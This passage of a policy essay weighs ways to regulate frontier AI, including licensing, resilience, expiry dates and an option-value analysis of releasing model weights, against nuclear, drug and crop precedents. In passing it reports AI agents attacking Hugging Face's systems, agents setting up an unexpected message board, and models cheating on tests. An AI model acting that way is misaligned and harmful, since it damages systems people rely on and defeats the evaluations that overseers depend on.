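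The comparison with aircraft is only partly reassuring. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process with a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aircraft engineers also know far more about why planes fail than AI developers know about why models misbehave.

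The plan identifies five difficulties, and the events of 2026 bear on all of them:

- **Hidden use.** A developer might use an unapproved model internally, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began.
- **Complete requirements.** The regulator has to list everything a model must satisfy before release. OpenAI hadn't expected its agents to set up a message board, and a regulator might not have either.
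- **Reliable experiments.** Models can outgrow the tests or cheat on them, as METR found.
- **The computing threshold.** A smaller model might be dangerous, and a huge one might be harmless.
- **The burden on developers.** A new model can be out of date within months, so a slow process could cost more than it saves.

The third step could also repeat a mistake from nuclear power. If the regulator writes the requirements during training, a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it knows what it must prove. The FAA normally judges an aircraft by the standards in force when the manufacturer applied, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would need an exception for unforeseen dangers, which officials might come to overuse.

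Only Congress could create a lasting scheme of this kind. The law would also have to cover foreign models. Otherwise, customers could download a similar model from abroad while a company waited for approval. Even controlling access to American data centres wouldn't solve this, because developers can train models elsewhere.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor give three signs that a government measure is extraordinary. It restricts people to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order. A measure needn't have all three, but each one raises the standard of evidence it should meet.

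The three signs predate the June restrictions, which clearly had all of them. Nobody had reported an attack, the restrictions cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and a single letter imposed them without a vote or a hearing. A licensing law would have the first two signs but not the third, because legislators would debate and pass it. The voluntary framework scores low because companies can decline to take part.

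They also ask supporters of strict rules to say where they would stop. A government that begins by reviewing a few closed models may next want to ban open weights, and then to limit where researchers can travel. The nuclear system didn't need rebuilding every few years, but AI abilities will keep spreading as computing gets cheaper. This is fair, but a law could meet the demand by naming the abilities it covers and expiring unless Congress renews it.

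Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, and their main precedent for it is the early internet. When worms began spreading through networks, software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and repaired weaknesses faster, and governments didn't ration computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

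The precedent supports resilience as a defense against ordinary criminals, but it is weaker evidence that resilience works against AI agents that act on their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a technology company, found previously unknown flaws in its systems, and a small hospital is probably easier to break into. Resilience would still reduce the damage from such agents, but it would not make them act safely.

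Much of the June order is about resilience. Trump told agencies to create a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, hire more security specialists, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But he provided no new money. He asked the budget office to check whether existing grants had money to spare, and made the whole order subject to available funds.

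Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that resilience gets neglected because it requires legislators, agencies and private operators to cooperate. The president can impose a restriction alone, and it seems to put the burden on the companies that created the danger. If they are right, governments may keep choosing restrictions that people can get around instead of more lasting defences.

### Can an agency that can hardly refuse still overregulate?

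A weak regulator can't hold up the AI industry for decades, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did to nuclear power by making every new plant wait for permission. But it can still overregulate, because a rule that is easy to evade can have large costs and almost no benefits.

Suppose AI-assisted attacks would do $50 billion of harm a year, and a rule on American models costs $10 billion a year. If the rule prevents 80% of the harm, it saves $40 billion and is well worth having. If most attackers switch to open-weight models and the rule prevents only 10% of the harm, it saves $5 billion, which is less than it costs, and is overregulation. The encryption controls came closer to the second case, because they hurt the companies that obeyed them more than the people they were meant to stop.

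An agency can also overregulate without refusing anything. If it can stop a product with a letter, developers have reason to accept its requests, delay launches and leave out features, and nobody records those losses as rejections. Its officials would probably get more blame for an attack that used a model they had allowed than for delaying a model, just as FDA officials get more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Developers also can't plan around a standard they haven't seen.

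The losses from delay look small so far. The June restrictions lasted 18 days and the voluntary reviews take up to 30 days, whereas American drug approvals often took years in the 1960s. The dispute over export powers matters mainly because of how a later government might use those powers after a serious attack.

Giving an agency more formal power could make overregulation less likely. A law that let it refuse the release of a closed model on published grounds, within a deadline and subject to appeal, would restrict officials more than letting them act by improvised letter, as long as the law also barred them from using other powers to get a faster decision. It would do little about open-weight models, because a refusal works only until someone else publishes a similar model. For those, public money is better spent on stronger defences.

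## Which mistake can be undone?

People who want strict rules for frontier AI often say that only one of a regulator's two mistakes is permanent. If officials wrongly block a model, the developer can release it later. If they wrongly allow it and the developer publishes its weights, nobody can collect all the copies or reverse a global disaster. On this view, a government that is unsure should block the model. Alexander's betting argument is an extreme version of the same idea.

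### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area. If people will know more later about what the area is worth, that is a reason to wait, because developing it now destroys the chance to use that knowledge.

Suppose a government must decide whether a developer may publish the weights of a new model. Publishing brings a gain of 10 units in the first year. After that, the model has a 75% chance of bringing a gain of 100 units and a 25% chance of doing 100 units of harm. By the end of the first year, testers will know which outcome to expect. The table also shows what happens if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can switch the model off.

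| Choice | First year | Later, if safe | Later, if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 100 | −100 | 60 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Release on the developer's servers, withdraw if harmful | 10 | 100 | 0 | 85 |

Waiting is better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value and would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting gives up the first year's gain of 10 units but avoids a 25% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 25. Publishing now would be better only if the first year's gain were above 25. This holds even for a government that is not averse to risk.

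With the same numbers, it is better to release a model at once if its developer can withdraw it. So the argument for waiting is strong for open-weight models and much weaker for models that run only on a company's servers. It is somewhat stronger for a server-only model that could do permanent harm before anyone switched it off, as an agent that broke into a hospital's systems might.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the government learns something while it waits. If only use would reveal the harm, as Gans suggests for classrooms, the government would know no more after a year, and publishing then would be worth 50, less than the 60 from publishing now. The second is that the government is willing to end the delay. If there is a one in five chance that the wait becomes permanent, the value of waiting falls from 75 to 60, the same as publishing now. The history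 of reactors, medicines and crops is some guide to how likely a permanent delay is.

### How long the rules lasted

By late 2026 governments had loosened the rules in all three cases, but only in part.

| | When the strict rule began | Main steps to loosen it | Years it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US reactors** | 1970s, as requirements multiplied | New licensing path, 2026 | About 50 |
| **US medicines** | 1962 | Faster route for serious diseases, 1992; one trial can be enough, 1997 | 30–35 |
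| **Gene-edited crops in the EU** | 2018, when the EU's top court put them under the rules for engineered crops | New law, 2026, mostly applying from 2028 | 8–10 |

Congress ordered the NRC in 2019 to write rules for new kinds of reactor, and the agency finished them in March 2026. The new rules, called Part 53, are the first new set of licensing rules since 1989 and the first major update of the standards since 1956 (NRC, 2026). The old rules assumed that ordinary water cooled the reactor, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 covers any type of reactor and lets developers complete licensing in stages. It is optional and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). Officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half (Nuclear Engineering International,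 2026), but nobody has yet built a plant under the new rules.

Meanwhile, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 had given the NRC 18 months to rewrite all its regulations. It also set time limits for decisions, with 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for keeping existing ones running. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists what followed in the first year, including a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming and the first approval to restart a reactor that was being decommissioned. In October the NRC let developers reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, which ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls the first major change to reactor rules under the order. In November it published strict timetables for hearings on disputed licences, according to The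 National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The NRC has also proposed to drop the principle that operators keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which critics blame for the regulatory ratchet. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the principle is about fifty years old and that the change could take effect early in 2027. The president had also told the agency to consider fixed limits on radiation, but it did not adopt that suggestion. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is definitely safe, and kept the assumption that any dose carries some risk. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists agrees with that assumption. But he told Reuters, in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator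 proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

Drug rules loosened earlier and more gradually. For decades the FDA read the 1962 law as requiring at least two convincing trials, because a single positive result could be a fluke. In 1992 it began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, with a further trial to follow. In 1997 Congress let the FDA accept one good trial plus supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, counted the studies behind every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024. He found that the most common number from 2017 on was one and that industry sponsored a growing share of the studies, and he worries about the strength of the evidence.

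Early in 2026 the FDA's leaders tried to go further, announcing in a medical journal that one trial would be the default for all new drugs. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre for more than 20 years, said this would mainly affect common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs already needed only one trial, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). A consultant told BioSpace that the change would shift power towards companies, since the FDA would now have to ask for a second trial (*FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*).

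By July those leaders had left. The agency's revised draft guidance doesn't explicitly endorse the new default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026), and the acting commissioner referred people to official guidance for FDA policy. Congress wrote the 1997 change into a statute, and it has lasted almost 30 years, while the 2026 announcement was in doubt within about six months.

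The European Union's new law on gene-edited plants ended more than eight years of negotiations, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). It divides the plants into two groups. Those whose changes could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding will mostly count as conventional once officials have verified them. The others stay under the old rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale. Officials will therefore look mainly at the finished plant instead of the method, which is close to what Wesseler and Zilberman wanted. Most of the law will apply from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

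Many of the EU's rules remain strict. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, plants that tolerate weedkiller or make insecticide don't qualify for the easier route, organic farmers can't use gene-edited plants, and member states may still ban the cultivation of plants in the stricter group. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no route of their own. Golden Rice, which carries genes from other species, would also fall under the old rules.

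Governments can reverse a false rejection, but in these cases it took them between eight and about fifty years. The figures are rough because some of the old requirements were worth having, and nobody can say exactly when each rule began to do more harm than good.

### What nobody got back

A regulator can withdraw a rule in a day, but an industry that has shrunk may take decades to recover. AI Impacts notes that countries still build reactors to designs developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows the design of an American experiment that produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s. The knowledge survived well enough for another country to use it half a century later, but the field had barely advanced in the meantime.

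Manufacturing skills survived less well in the United States. The reactor vessels for the two new units at Vogtle came from a South Korean company, because no American forge could make the largest pieces. Regulation is only partly to blame, because utilities also had other reasons to stop ordering reactors.

Regulators can lose skills too. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after many staff left the year before. An agency short of experts has to take longer or check less,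 so a government that cuts staff along with rules may not get the faster reviews it wanted.

Deaths during the delay are the clearest permanent loss. If the earlier rough figure of 500 deaths a year from American nuclear rules is right, loosening those rules in 2026 does nothing for people who died before then. Reform also comes too late for patients who died waiting for a drug and children who went blind for lack of vitamin A, to whatever extent regulation caused the wait.

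Both mistakes therefore do permanent harm, but there is good reason to fear catastrophe more than delay. The harm from a delay builds up year by year, and a government that notices can end the delay, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

A false approval can also cause false rejections later. Thalidomide helped bring about the 1962 drug law, and Three Mile Island led to new requirements for American reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that hastily loosening nuclear rules could lead to catastrophe and an "irreversible distrust" of the technology, which would set back the clean energy that reformers want. People who expect great benefits from AI have the same reason to worry about releasing a dangerous model.

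### Would a long halt need a police state?

Some people who fear AI want an indefinite halt to its development. Barnett thinks this would eventually need a worldwide police state, because research could move to countries with looser rules, and better methods might one day let someone build a very capable system on a personal computer. Preventing that would mean watching a great many people. If the halt led to the permanent tyranny that Belrose fears, it would be a mistake that nobody could undo.

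Barnett does not rule out a police state in every case, because he agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse if one were clearly about to happen. But he thinks anyone proposing such a government needs strong evidence, and in 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe abstract and detached from how real AI systems behave. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about real systems, but it falls far short of showing that a catastrophe is near.

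Jeffrey Heninger replies, in the AI Impacts essay, that people have held back frightening technologies for about fifty years with ordinary laws, treaties and disapproval. Besides nuclear power, he mentions cloning soldiers, which nobody has done, and genetically modifying humans, which one Chinese researcher did before the authorities arrested him. The most powerful nuclear bomb ever exploded was tested in 1961, and he thinks test bans have probably helped prevent larger explosions since. Ordinary law can also reach people who move abroad, as when American prosecutors tried the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved to the Bahamas with his business.

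Heninger adds that stopping people from inventing something is much easier than stopping them from copying it. This supports acting before a dangerous system exists rather than waiting for proof of danger.

Biological weapons are a less comforting case. No country openly has a programme, but the Soviet Union signed the treaties against such weapons and secretly kept developing them. If a single sufficiently capable AI system could cause a global disaster, one country cheating in this way might be enough to bring it about.

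The falling cost of training is a bigger problem for Heninger's argument. A power reactor will always need a large site, but training an AI model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 advanced chips today and better methods halve that number every year. It would need about 100 chips after ten years and a single chip after 17. Enforcing a halt would at first mean inspecting a few data centres, but eventually it would mean inspecting homes. Heninger expects progress on methods to slow dramatically once money and talent leave the field. If the number halved only every five years, it would take fifty years to fall to about 100 chips, and ordinary inspection might work for most of that time. Nobody has good evidence on how much a halt would slow research on these methods.

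The two sides disagree less than the phrase "police state" suggests. Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for fifty years, but thinks a thousand-year delay would take something more dramatic. Heninger doubts that even a police state would last a thousand years, because any institution survives only if each new generation believes in it.

Heninger's evidence also supports his opponents' case. If ordinary institutions can stop a technology for fifty years without anyone planning it, a pause that legislators mean to last a year could last for decades. He finds that tolerable because society carried on without cheap nuclear power, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases would see it as a very large loss.

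### Expiry dates, triggers and deadlines

Legislators can lower the chance that a temporary rule becomes permanent by deciding in advance how it will end. The simplest way is to set an expiry date, after which the rule lapses unless they renew it.

An expiry date has worked well in drug regulation. The 1992 law that lets the FDA charge companies for reviews lasts only five years at a time. If it lapsed, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, and companies would wait longer for decisions. The FDA and the companies therefore bargain before each renewal over how fast the agency must work. Congress included the first renewal in the 1997 law that also allowed approval based on one trial, so the expiry date helped prompt legislators to revisit the older rules.

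In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for nuclear accidents, as temporary help for a new industry. The cap was meant to last ten years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. It may deserve to survive, but the reactor owners who benefit from it had good reason to keep asking for extensions. With a limit on AI models, the organised and wealthy party would be the developers, and they would want the limit to lapse. An expiry date could then end a rule that was still preventing harm.

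A trigger ends a rule when something specific happens. The five EU governments that blocked engineered crops in 1999 said they would do so until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing. Those rules took effect in April 2004, and approvals resumed the next month. This was a good trigger because anyone could tell whether the EU had met it. "Until AI is safe" would be a bad one because people would argue indefinitely about whether it had been met. Tying a trigger to a particular test is also risky, since the best models outgrew METR's 2025 test in 14 months.

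Legislators can also set a deadline for officials to replace an old rule. The 2019 law gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to produce Part 53, and the agency finished about 21 months early, though pressure from the White House may have helped. Other deadlines have been missed. American law requires many drug trials to post their results within a year, but Kaplan found that the average delay was longer. A deadline can also make officials rush. In May, senators asked the NRC whether its smaller staff, working under strict time limits, might skip steps.

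For AI, it would make sense for the default to depend on what people can undo. A restriction on a model that runs on its developer's servers could lapse after a few months unless officials published reasons for renewing it. A restriction on publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities could stay until outside testers had answered a stated question about the model, with a fixed deadline for their answer. In the example at the start of this section, a one in five chance of permanent delay made waiting no better than publishing at once. If such provisions cut that chance to one in twenty, waiting would be worth about 71 units, compared with 60 for publishing at once.
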